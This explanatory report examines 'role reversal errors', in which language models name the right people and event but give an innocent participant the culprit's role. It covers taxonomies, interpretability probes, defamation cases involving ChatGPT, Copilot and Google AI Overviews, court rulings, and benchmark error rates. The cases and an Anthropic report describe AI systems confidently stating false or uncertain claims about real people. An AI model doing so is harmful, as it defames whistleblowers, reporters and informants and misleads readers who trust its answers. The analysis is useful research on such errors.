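# Role reversal errors when language models recall who did what in events

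## What is a role reversal error?

A role reversal error occurs when a language model names the real people and the real event but gives at least one person someone else's role. A language model is a program that continues text by predicting what comes next, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. Suppose Dana accused Lee of defrauding Kim, but a model says that Lee accused Dana. The model has the right names and the right fraud, but it has swapped the accuser and the accused. ChatGPT made a similar error about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, when it described him as a convict in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose.

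The Dana case has three people and three roles: accuser, accused and victim. If each person fills a different role, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible assignments.

| Accuser | Accused | Victim | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Lee | Kim | True |
| Lee | Dana | Kim | Accuser and accused trade places |
| Dana | Kim | Lee | Accused and victim trade places |
| Kim | Lee | Dana | Accuser and victim trade places |
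| Lee | Kim | Dana | All three move |
| Kim | Dana | Lee | All three move |

Only one of the six rows is true, and four of the five false rows have the wrong suspect. All six use the same three names and the same two concepts, accusing and defrauding, so a check that looks only for the right names and topic would pass them all. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler pair of statements, one about a model that plans to deceive its user and one about a user who plans to deceive the model. The two share every concept and differ only in who does what. The number of wrong answers also grows quickly with the number of people. Eight people can be assigned to eight roles in 40,320 ways, only one of which is true.

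### Events, agents and patients

An event here includes both what happens and the participants involved. The agent is the participant who performs the action (never an "AI agent" in this report), and the patient is the one to whom the action is done. Linguists call these thematic roles, which differ from grammatical subject and object. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a tiger and a panther. "The tiger punched the panther" and "the panther was punched by the tiger" have different subjects but the same agent, the tiger. "The panther punched the tiger" keeps the grammar of the first sentence but reverses the roles.

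Some participants are not clearly agents or patients, so Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025), in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, use a theory that describes both roles by graded properties. A typical agent acts on purpose and starts the event, while a typical patient undergoes some change. Spaulding and colleagues also note that philosophers since Aristotle have tied moral agency to responsibility for one's acts. Recalling the wrong person as the agent of a crime therefore also shifts the blame to that person.

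The Dana sentence describes two events, one inside the other. PropBank, a database that lists the roles for each sense of a verb, has an entry *Predicate: indict* for the sense "accuse of a crime", whose roles are an accuser (the agent), an accused, and a crime. Its entry *defraud* has a fraudster (the agent) and a defrauded party. Lee is therefore the patient of the accusing and the agent of the alleged defrauding. The annotated examples in *defraud.01* include a real sentence with this structure, in which the company GE "was accused of defrauding the Pentagon" and is labelled as the agent of the defrauding. The label applies whether or not any fraud took place. A model can therefore keep every person in the right role and still state an accusation as fact. That is a separate error, but it does similar damage and can easily occur in the same answer.

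A role assignment maps each role to the person who fills it. In the invented case, the assignment *f* is *f*(accuser) = Dana, *f*(accused) = Lee, *f*(victim) = Kim. A model's answer implies its own assignment, *g*. The answer contains a role reversal error when *g* covers the same event and the same people as *f*, but assigns at least one role to someone who has a different role in *f*.

The roles that cause trouble in practice are social ones: accuser, accused, victim, witness, investigator and reporter. Each comes from a smaller event within the affair. An investigator is the agent of an inquiry and a reporter is the agent of an article, but neither has any part in the fraud. A witness testifies, but only saw or heard about the deed. One person can hold two of these roles, as when a victim makes the accusation, so the six roles don't always belong to six different people. The definition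 of a role reversal error still applies in those cases.

### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Suppose a court later convicted Lee, and a journalist named Ravi covered the trial. Four kinds of false answer about the case look similar, and a reader needs to know some of the facts to tell them apart.

An answer can be a role reversal error only if the underlying event happened. If a model says that Dana accused Lee of bribing a judge, and nobody made such a charge, the answer is a fabrication, and swapping the names would not make it true. *HAD* (2025), a classification of model errors built for training detectors, draws a similar boundary. It counts an answer as faulty recall of a fact only if the answer introduces no newly fabricated entities or events, and it puts made-up entities in a separate category.

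If the event is real, the next question is whether the person in the answer had any part in it. Suppose the model says that a second Lee, a dentist in another town, defrauded Kim. This is entity conflation, which means merging two different people or organisations and attributing one's actions to the other. An error is of this kind if the claim is true of somebody else and the person described was never involved.

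In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) formalized a test of this kind for products and customer records rather than people. For each claim a system makes about its chosen item, they check whether the evidence on that item supports it and, if not, whether the evidence on another item does. They distinguish these misattributions from claims that have no source anywhere. Their results suggest the distinction is useful, because models can make different kinds of error that a customer could not tell apart by seeing only the wrong answer. In telecom customer-service tasks, every binding error they recorded for two of the models, Qwen and Llama, was a detail that belonged to another entity, while every one they recorded for a third, Mixtral, contradicted the chosen entity's own record and came from neither another entity nor the user's request.

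In the remaining answers, the event is real and the person was involved in it. In a full swap, two people trade roles, as in "Dana defrauded Kim, and Lee reported it." Exchanging Dana and Lee throughout makes the statement true. Correcting only one name is not enough, since "Lee accused Dana" would become "Dana accused Dana". (The two rows of the table in which all three people change roles show the same error with a third person involved.) In a one-sided error, such as "Ravi defrauded Kim", a bystander who had an innocent part in the same affair is given the culprit's role, and Lee, the real culprit, may be left out. Replacing Ravi with Lee is enough to correct the claim. "Bystander" here includes witnesses, investigators, whistleblowers and journalists.

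The term role reversal error covers the full swap and the displaced bystander, but not conflation or fabrication. Real answers often mix these errors. For example, "Ravi served six years for defrauding Kim" puts Ravi in Lee's place and, if the court gave Lee two years, also invents the length of the sentence. It therefore makes sense to test each claim in an answer separately.

Existing classifications mostly do not separate these cases. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) sorted the errors in machine-written news summaries. They noted agent-patient swaps but classed them as "Entity Error", together with plain substitutions such as naming a COVID-19 vaccine when the article was about the Ebola vaccine. *Don't Believe Everything You Read* (2023) groups a full swap, in which "Mohit asked Darlene about the test" becomes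 Darlene asking Mohit, with pronouns that refer to the wrong noun. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) classes a misstatement of Edison's role in inventing the light bulb as a "relation error".

The annotators' guide in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) defines an entity error as one that can be corrected by changing a single entity, and a relation error as a wrong relationship, as in "Barack Obama is the wife of Michelle Obama". "Ravi defrauded Kim" is therefore an entity error. "Lee accused Dana" is not, because changing one name can't correct it. Changing "accused" to "was accused by" does, so it seems to be a relation error. The guide's wording thus puts the two kinds of error covered here in different categories, while Pagnoni and colleagues would put both in one.

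Newer work has not settled the matter. *InFi-Check* (2026) still sorts errors within a single statement into predicate, entity and circumstance errors, and it creates some of its test errors by replacing an element with a plausible but wrong one from the same document. When the replaced element is a person, the result is very nearly the displaced bystander, though the paper doesn't use that name. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared the categories of many error-detection benchmarks and found only many-to-many correspondences between them. None of the categories they list is specifically for exchanged roles.

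A published figure for "entity errors" therefore doesn't show how common role reversals are, and nobody can work that out without going back to the individual examples. Even when people look at the examples, they disagree about how to classify them. Pagnoni and colleagues had three annotators judge each sentence, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual, but only 0.39 on the category of error among sentences that all three had marked as wrong. The errors may also have become harder to sort. According to *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024), older models trained specially for summarizing tended to simply swap entities, whereas large language models produced more intricate misattributions.

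### Recall from training and recall from context

Most of those classifications come from research on summarization, where the model is given a document with the correct account. Questions about a person often come without a document, so the model has to recall who did what.

In recall from training, a model answers from its weights, the numbers set during training that don't change while people use the model. In recall from context, it answers from text in the prompt, such as an article the user pasted in. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) calls the first case "parametric memory only" and uses the real world as the standard of truth. For the second case, it allows other standards, such as a rule that a supplied document overrides stored knowledge.

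When a model makes a role reversal error in recalling an event from its context, it has lost track of who did what even though the text states it, perhaps only a few hundred words earlier. When the model is recalling an event from training, the error may come from how it stored the event. One known weakness in storage is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is related to B" fails when asked for the same fact starting from B.

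Faithfulness to a source is also different from factual accuracy, as Belikova and Rykov stress. If a web page has already confused Dana with Lee, a faithful summary will repeat the false claim about Dana. A model that ignored the page and answered correctly from its weights would be accurate but unfaithful to the source.

Search-based assistants use both kinds of recall at once. The software runs a search, places extracts from the results in the prompt, and has the model write an answer. The model's stored associations still influence it while it does this. They affect how it words the search query (if it writes one), how it understands an ambiguous name, and what it fills in where an extract breaks off. Suppose an extract mentions Dana, Lee, Kim and a fraud charge but ends before the accuser is identified. The model will probably name an accuser anyway, and that choice can only come from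 its weights or from a guess at what is plausible. A link beside the sentence shows only that the page was available, so the reader can't tell from the link whether the role came from the page.

### Looking inside the model

To find where a model mixes up the roles, researchers study the computation it does between receiving the prompt and giving the answer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and readers need to know only a few of their parts to follow this report.

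The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, a long list of numbers: 768 of them in GPT-2 Small, an early model that Denning and colleagues studied, and 5,120 in Qwen3.6-27B, one of those in the work of Dawlah and colleagues. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller model and 64 in the larger. Each layer reads it and adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and one layer's work on it comes to roughly

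*h*(new) = *h*(old) + *a* + *m*

where *a* comes from the attention heads and *m* from the feed-forward layer.

An attention head copies a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens to the current one. At "defrauding", for instance, a head might add information from "Lee". The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector without using the others. Researchers studying recall from training often look for stored facts in these layers. In a model that processes text from left to right, the vector at "Dana" cannot contain information from "accused", which comes later, so any record of who accused whom has to be on later tokens. Denning and colleagues therefore used the vector at the full stop to represent the whole sentence.

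After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. When the model is asked who made the accusation, its answer depends on how probable "Dana" is compared with "Lee".

A linear probe is a simple classifier used to extract a piece of information from these vectors. It computes a weighted sum, *w*·*h* + *b*, and outputs "agent" if the result is positive and "patient" if it is negative. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on sentences whose roles they know, then test the probe on others. Good accuracy on new sentences shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because the researchers chose the weights and the model's own later layers may never use the vector in that way. The probe may also have learned something about particular words, so Dawlah and colleagues also tested probes on pairs of nouns, such as driver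 and passenger, that were absent from the probe's training.

Testing whether a model uses a vector requires an intervention, which means changing the vector and observing the effect on the output. Dawlah and colleagues added a fixed direction to the residual stream of Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, at a chosen token. Shifting the stream one way raised the log-odds that the model would name a given person as the agent by 0.94, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. Shifting it the other way lowered the log-odds by 0.99. A random direction of the same strength changed them by only 0.01. This comparison matters because any large enough change to the stream may disturb an answer.

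Even a clean result of this sort shows only that the direction affects what the model reports about a role, not that the model uses the direction to determine the role. To test this, Dawlah and colleagues compared each push with one along the direction fitted for somebody who does not appear in the sentence. Probes and interventions also require access to the model's internal activations, which outsiders have for open models such as Gemma and Qwen but not for the ChatGPT model that made the error about Brian Hood.

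## Which real people have been given the wrong role, and what followed?

In the three clearest public cases of role reversal error, an AI system described someone with an innocent part in a criminal case as the criminal. Brian Hood had reported the crime, Martin Bernklau had covered the trials as a journalist, and James Keene had gone undercover to get a suspected killer to confess. Many other people have complained about false AI statements, including the radio host Mark Walters, who lost a defamation suit against OpenAI in 2025. Most of those complaints concern a different kind of error.

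### Brian Hood

In 2005 Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and blew the whistle. He recalled in The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant* that nearly a decade of court proceedings followed, with guilty pleas and heavy financial penalties. The Supreme Court of Victoria commended his courage.

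By early 2023 Hood was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, and members of the public began telling him that ChatGPT's answers named him as one of the guilty parties (Prakash, 2023, *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*). According to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT falsely told voters their mayor was jailed for bribery* (2023), the answers included false claims that he had pleaded guilty to bribery and corruption and gone to prison. Hood remembers the supposed sentence as 30 months. His lawyer also objected to a claim that he had authorised payments to an arms dealer to win a contract in Malaysia. Hood told The Courier that an answer would run to five or six paragraphs, some with entirely correct names, dates and places, followed by the claim that he had been to jail.

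ChatGPT had no search engine for ordinary users at the time, so this was recall from training. The error was one-sided, since ChatGPT gave a whistleblower the role of the people he had exposed. The guilty pleas were real but belonged to other people in the same affair, although Hood told The Washington Post that ChatGPT had "completely created this thing from scratch". The 30 months and the arms dealer could be another defendant's details or inventions, and the press reports don't show which.

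In late March 2023 Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal letter and gave it 28 days to correct the errors. By Hood's account the company ignored the letter at first, then replied aggressively and relied on a small disclaimer on its website. He gave up in February 2024, before any court had ruled, partly because of the cost of a trial. Wilding (2024) pointed out another reason, which was that it would be hard to prove ChatGPT had shown the statement to enough people to justify substantial damages. By then the newer version of ChatGPT no longer repeated the claim, which reduced any damages further.

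### Martin Bernklau

Bernklau is a German journalist who spent decades reporting on trials in and around Tübingen. In the summer of 2024 he entered his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that draws on the Bing search engine. The German broadcaster SWR reported that August that Copilot had described him as a confessed child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a swindler. Copilot also gave his address and telephone number.

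Copilot attributed to Bernklau several crimes at once, all of them the crimes of defendants whose trials he had covered. This is therefore also a one-sided error, though his connection with the crimes was much weaker than Hood's, since he only wrote about them and Hood worked at the company that paid the bribes. Copilot was using search, so the pages it retrieved probably included Bernklau's own articles.

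Bernklau filed a criminal complaint. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to pursue it, reasoning that no real person was the author of the statements. Bavaria's data protection authority then raised the matter with Microsoft. The statements disappeared but returned within days.

### James Keene

Keene was serving a ten-year sentence for a drug conspiracy in the 1990s when federal authorities offered him a chance at release. In return, he was to move to another prison, befriend a suspected serial killer named Larry Hall and get him to confess. Keene was a convicted criminal himself, but in Hall's case he was the informant. Apple TV dramatised the story in the series *Black Bird*.

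The false statements appeared in Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries at the top of many search pages. The fullest account is Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report by a small site that follows AI lawsuits. It describes Keene's allegations, not court findings. Keene says that in late May 2025 Google described him as serving life without parole "for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia", and later as serving life for murdering three women. He says the Wikipedia article contained no such thing. He also says that in June 2026 an Overview still described him as serving life without parole, now "in Butner, North Carolina".

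The last detail can be compared with Hall's record. Hall is serving life without parole, and press accounts of his case place him in the federal prison at Butner. Keene met him in Missouri and left prison long ago. A model inventing a prison sentence would be unlikely to choose Butner by chance, so it seems to have attributed Hall's sentence and location to Keene. An Overview could have picked up the phrase "life sentence" from reports of the lawsuit, which had put it next to Keene's name by June 2026, but that wouldn't explain Butner.

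Google's statement seems to combine Hall's life sentence with three murder convictions he doesn't have. His sentence is for kidnapping a fifteen-year-old girl, Jessica Roach, and although investigators suspect him of many killings, that case produced no murder conviction. The error is a role reversal mixed with fabrication, or perhaps with suspicions reported as convictions.

Keene's suit also covers statements unrelated to Hall. According to Bot Mutiny, Overviews in 2026 called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a former drug kingpin, and one added weapons to his real 1996 sentence. Keene says he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge. If he is right, those answers exaggerate his record without giving anyone the wrong role.

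Keene says he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI platform. The case moved from an Illinois state court to a federal court in September 2025. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of it to proceed, and on 14 October Keene filed an amended complaint saying that false statements had continued into late September. Google had not answered the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day.

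### Complaints about other kinds of error

Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, learned in 2023 that ChatGPT had produced a false claim that he sexually harassed students, citing a 2018 Washington Post article that does not exist. According to Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, the answer also described a trip to Alaska that never took place and listed Turley as teaching at a university where he had never taught. Because there was no underlying incident, this is a fabrication rather than a role reversal.

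The claim about Walters was also a fabrication, though it looks more like a role error at first because it was attached to a real lawsuit. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) describes how a ChatGPT user researching a lawsuit that involved the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, received an answer suggesting that Walters had been embezzling from the foundation. The lawsuit was about something else, and Walters had no part in it. Nobody had alleged embezzlement, so replacing his name with that of an actual party would only have falsely accused somebody else.

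Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT in 2024 who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. It got his home town and the number and sex of his children right, but it invented the murders, whereas the bribery in Hood's case in Australia really happened. The answers about Hood contained just as much accurate detail, so such detail doesn't show whether a model has invented an event or reversed the roles in a real one.

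Jeffery Battle, a veteran and businessman who teaches aerospace, sued Microsoft in July 2023. According to *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (2024), he alleged that an AI answer in Bing attributed to him the crimes of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban and pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. This is entity conflation, because the businessman had no role in those crimes. The court later sent the dispute to arbitration.

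Similarly, Google's AI Overview falsely linked two medium-sized publishers in Munich to scams. According to UTS (2026), this happened when someone searched for the companies and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam". *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* attributes the error to confusion with other companies, so it is also a case of conflation.

The suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, is harder to classify because it concerns 22 statements. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists the statements, dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025. Most allege crimes or accusations, such as a shooting, a rape and the abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck says that the sources Google's AI cited were also invented, and Google does not contend that any of the statements is true. On his account, nearly all of them are fabrications.

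Four of the 22 statements say that Starbuck was involved in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. These don't fit the categories well. The riot was real, but a role reversal error would require Starbuck to have had some other part in it, and he does not claim to have been a witness or a reporter there. Conflation is the closest category, but there is no identifiable rioter with whom the model confused him.

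| Person or company | System and year | Search in use? | Kind of error | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | ChatGPT, 2023 | No | One-sided role reversal | Legal letter, no lawsuit, dropped in 2024 |
| Martin Bernklau | Copilot, 2024 | Yes | One-sided role reversal | Prosecutors declined to act |
| James Keene | AI Overviews, 2025–26 | Yes | One-sided role reversal, partly fabrication | Part of the suit may proceed, nothing proved |
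| Jonathan Turley | ChatGPT, 2023 | No | Fabrication | None |
| Mark Walters | ChatGPT, 2023 | No | Fabrication | Judgment for OpenAI, 2025 |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | ChatGPT, 2024 | No | Fabrication | Data protection complaint, 2025 |
| Jeffery Battle | Bing, 2023 | Yes | Entity conflation | Sent to arbitration |
| Two Munich publishers | AI Overviews, 2026 ruling | Yes | Entity conflation | Preliminary injunction against Google |
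| Robby Starbuck | Google's AI products, 2025 | Not stated | Mostly fabrication | Suit may proceed, nothing proved |

None of these cases is a clear full swap. In the statements that the press and the courts have quoted, the models turn the whistleblower, reporter or informant into the culprit, but they don't give the real culprit that person's role. Models may tend not to make the second error, or it may have gone unreported because only the wrongly accused person had a reason to complain and nobody checked what the models said about the real culprit.

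### What the courts have decided about disclaimers

The companies' most common defence is that they warn users about mistakes. OpenAI made this point in its letters to Hood. Google used it against Keene in January 2026, when it told the Illinois court that disclaimers stop ordinary users from reading an AI Overview as a statement of fact, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026).

The defence has worked once, in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A Georgia judge refused to dismiss Walters's suit in January 2024, but on 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It considered whether a reasonable reader in that situation would have taken the answer as fact, and whether the actual reader did. The only reader knew ChatGPT's limits, had seen several warnings during his research and concluded for himself that the answer was false, according to *What Walters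 v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026). Tedone considers the result hard to dispute on those facts.

The facts of Walters's case were unusually good for OpenAI, though. Hood heard about ChatGPT's answers from members of the public in the area he governed, not from researchers checking a court file. A role reversal error is also harder to catch than the false claim that Walters embezzled money, because a voter who looked up the bribery scandal would have found that it was real and that Hood's name appeared in it.

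Google relied on *Walters* in Delaware, but on 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit. She pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence, including expert testimony on how users encountered the warnings, while she had no evidence of which disclaimer Google had shown to whom. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. At this stage a Delaware court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether he could possibly win, so her ruling doesn't indicate whether he will. Walters's case also got past this stage before he lost.

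Starbuck says Google's AI generated a message stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he accuses of constant falsehood. Because the threshold was low, Adams would not rule out that the figure was accurate, and used it to infer that other people had received the statements. The figure is very weak evidence, since a model that generates a false criminal record can also generate a false number. When Starbuck first sued, the law professor Eugene Volokh wrote in Reason (2025) that such "admissions" by an AI are not evidence of the facts. Starbuck has better support for the claim that the statements reached others, because he says two people approached him about things they had read or heard from Google's AI. According to Brittain (2025), Google says that he deliberately misused its tools to produce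 the statements and that he has not named anyone who was misled.

Bot Mutiny reports that the court in Keene's case considered it a disputed fact whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, and left it to be settled later.

The Regional Court in Munich, however, rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the answers themselves. The court noted that the sources cited by the Overview did not support its answer, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. Keene makes the same complaint about the reference to Wikipedia. A summary saves no work if readers have to open every link to check the answer, and few readers will do so.

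### Whose words are they?

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. A search engine that merely lists a defamatory page is therefore usually protected. It is an open question whether a summary written by a model also counts as somebody else's information.

Section 230 defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. Browning contrasts this definition with the usual protection for platforms. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that section 230 does not protect text that an AI generates. Google's three arguments for dismissal in Delaware concerned damages, publication and fault, and none relied on section 230. Google also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory. The Delaware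 ruling therefore leaves open whether the statute protects such text.

The argument is simplest for role reversal errors. Suppose, as Keene alleges, that the Wikipedia page gave his story correctly and the Overview wrongly described him as the killer. The names, the prison sentence and the crime then came from the page, but Google's software introduced the error. The position would be different if the page had mixed up the two men.

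The Munich court held that AI Overviews are Google's own statements because they combine and rewrite material from other sources into "independent, new, and substantive statements". Stanciuc (2026) reported the ruling on 10 June 2026 in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*. According to Security Management, the court also held that free speech does not protect these statements, because an algorithm produces them and they are not a person's opinion. It ordered Google to stop making the false claims about the two publishers, with fines of up to $285,000 for violations, and to pay 80 percent of the costs.

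German courts had already dealt with a smaller version of the problem. Browning mentions a man who won a case against Google after its autocomplete function added "Scientology" and "fraud" to his name. The Munich reasoning is also in tension with what prosecutors told Bernklau, which was that the accusation against him had no author. However, the prosecutors were applying criminal law, which requires a person to punish, and the Munich case was civil. The Munich ruling is not final, and Google said it would appeal. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) covered the company's objections on 15 June. In early July, UTS still described the decision as preliminary and the injunction as temporary.

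### Knowing about the error

American public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A model has no state of mind that a court can examine, so a plaintiff has to show what people at the company knew. According to Adams's summary of *Walters*, the plaintiff had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer would probably be false.

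This makes complaints legally important. Starbuck says Google's legal department received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements at issue came two days after the second letter. The court has not seen the letters and doesn't know which falsehoods they mentioned, but Adams held that they could support a finding of malice if they identified these statements and the responsible staff did nothing. Volokh gave the AI's supposed admissions no weight, but wrote in Reason that continuing to publish after actual notice might be enough. Keene, who is treated as a limited public figure, relies on the same theory, citing seventeen months of statements after his first complaint.

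Acting on such a notice is technically difficult. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that what a model has learned about a person is spread across huge lists of numbers, and that nobody can look through them and "just chop them out". If a court asks why Google did not simply correct the entry on Keene, it will have to consider that the model may not have a separate entry for Google to correct.

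Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that process personal data to keep it accurate, regardless of malice or whether anyone else has read it. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, cited this rule in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and make it delete the defamatory output and adjust its model. It also argued that a disclaimer cannot excuse inaccurate data. By then ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but noyb objected that the false data might still be inside the model.

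### Blocking a name

OpenAI had by then tried the cruder remedy of blocking answers. The Courier reported that after Hood's complaint, OpenAI made the older version of ChatGPT return an error message when someone asked about his past, while the updated version gave his role correctly. In December 2024 the technology site Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to produce certain names, including Hood's and Turley's.

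A block of this kind stops the defamation, but it also meant that users could no longer learn from ChatGPT that Hood had exposed the bribery. It applied to everyone else with his name too. Because users saw only an error message, they couldn't tell whether the model still linked Hood with the crime. The statements about Bernklau disappeared from Copilot but returned within days, so whatever Microsoft first did had not removed the cause, and the same could be true of the block on Hood's name.

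### How these cases came to light

All of these people found out about a system's output about them, were hurt by it and had some means of objecting. Hood found out because members of the public told him, and he later dropped his claim because of the cost, which he called "pretty prohibitive for the average person". Someone without a public office might never have heard about the error. A convict whom a model describes as the whistleblower has no reason to complain, so errors in that direction would almost never be reported.

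The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of how often these errors occur. Volokh's running count of American suits over false AI statements had reached nine in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, and he noted that the eighth and ninth alleged mischaracterisation rather than outright hallucination. The count covers all kinds of false statements, and a single role reversal among them, such as Keene's, doesn't show how many informants, witnesses or court reporters the same systems describe correctly.

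The record of each case is also incomplete. The public mostly sees the statements as screenshots or quotations chosen by the person complaining, often without the full conversation. This matters because a model may answer a leading question differently from a neutral one, and Google claims that Starbuck provoked the answers he received. Measuring an error rate would require asking the same neutral questions about many people whose roles are known, and counting both right and wrong answers.

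## How often do models assign the wrong role, with and without source documents?

Nobody appears to have measured how often the current leading models reverse people's roles. Existing error rates for factual questions, summaries and answers about the news probably each include some role reversals, but the reversals aren't counted separately. Researchers have directly tested one part of the problem and found that the search software that picks documents for a model often can't tell "A sued B" from "B sued A".

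### Factual questions without documents

Researchers usually test what a model recalls from training with short factual questions that it must answer without searching the web. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates and wrong labels from OpenAI's well-known SimpleQA set to make a cleaner set of 1,000 questions. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those the model attempted. Anthropic's later Mythos Preview got 70.2 percent of the questions right, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's own test report.

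Models that guess more readily when they don't know the answer give more false answers. On Wizwand's leaderboard *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, which has results from December 2025, OpenAI's small model o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. Another small OpenAI model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22 percent right but only 26 percent wrong, presumably because it declined to answer about half the questions. The larger gpt-5-thinking got 55 percent right and 40 percent wrong.

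Newer models show the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 and found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

None of these percentages is a rate of role reversal. If *e* is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly, and *s* is the share of those wrong answers that reverse a role, the rate is

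*r* = *e* × *s*

For gpt-5-thinking, the error rate *e* is 0.40, but nobody has published *s*, the share of errors that reverse roles. If *s* were 1 percent, the role reversal rate *r* would be 0.4 percent, and if *s* were 10 percent, *r* would be 4 percent. *s* is probably small, because a wrong date or place can't reverse a role. Even when the question asks for a person, the grader gives the same mark to a participant with a different role, a namesake and someone unconnected to the event. Short answers also can't show the kind of error ChatGPT made about Brian Hood, where much of a long answer was correct.

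OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking, with web search on, got about 1.0 percent of its claims wrong on FActScore, which checks longer answers, in this case biographies, claim by claim. This rate can't be compared directly with the SimpleQA figures, which measure errors per question and exclude search. A low error rate per claim can still leave many biographies with an error. If a biography contains 50 claims and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent.

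*Beyond Questions* (2026) describes a method that could be adapted to roles. It breaks what 20 models state about an entity into triples, which are short statements such as (Lee, convicted of, fraud), and an automatic judge compares each triple with reference material. The paper reports a contradiction rate of 11.5 percent overall, ranging from 3.1 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 25.3 percent for Llama 4 Scout. To test the judge, the researchers took true triples and replaced the last part of each with the matching part from another entity. The judge accepted only 2.2 percent of these altered triples, so it is good at catching errors close to entity conflation, but it might be worse at catching errors that swap two people within one event.

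In *MonperrusBench*, the computer scientist Martin Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography, so he needed no reference material. He found that leading models could detect known errors in the answers with high accuracy. But one person's biography can't give an error rate for people in general, and an academic's has few accusers and culprits to confuse. *Personal Data Accuracy in LLMs* calls the accuracy of personal data a "novel and overdue direction" in privacy research, which may explain why there are so few figures.

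### Summaries of a supplied text

Most research on recall from context uses summaries of news articles. Annotators compare each summary sentence with the article and label the faulty ones by type of error. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) tests whether language models can find the errors in summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues labelled this way.

Suppose an article says that Dana accused Lee of defrauding Kim, that Lee went to prison, and that Ravi covered the trial in Boston. Annotators using these labels would probably classify faulty summaries as follows.

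| Faulty summary | Label | Role reversal error? |
|---|---|---|
| Lee accused Dana. | Entity error (wrong participants) | Yes |
| Dana defended Lee. | Predicate error (wrong action) | No |
| Ravi covered the trial in Chicago. | Circumstance error (wrong place or time) | No |
| Ravi covered Lee's trial and then went to prison himself. | Entity error | Yes |
| Lee stood trial. Ravi covered it. He went to prison. | Coreference error, if "he" refers to Ravi | Yes |
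| Dana had accused Lee before. | Out-of-article error | No |

Role reversals therefore fall under at least two of these labels. Wrong attribution is another common category. If a summary attributes Dana's accusation to Ravi, it gives a journalist the accuser's role, and an annotator would probably call this an entity error too. But "attribution" can also mean the link between a statement and its source. *Where did you get that?* (2025) adapts the 2021 labels to this second meaning. Annotators compare each statement in a summary with the passages cited for it, and check whether the statement gets the participants, action or circumstances wrong.

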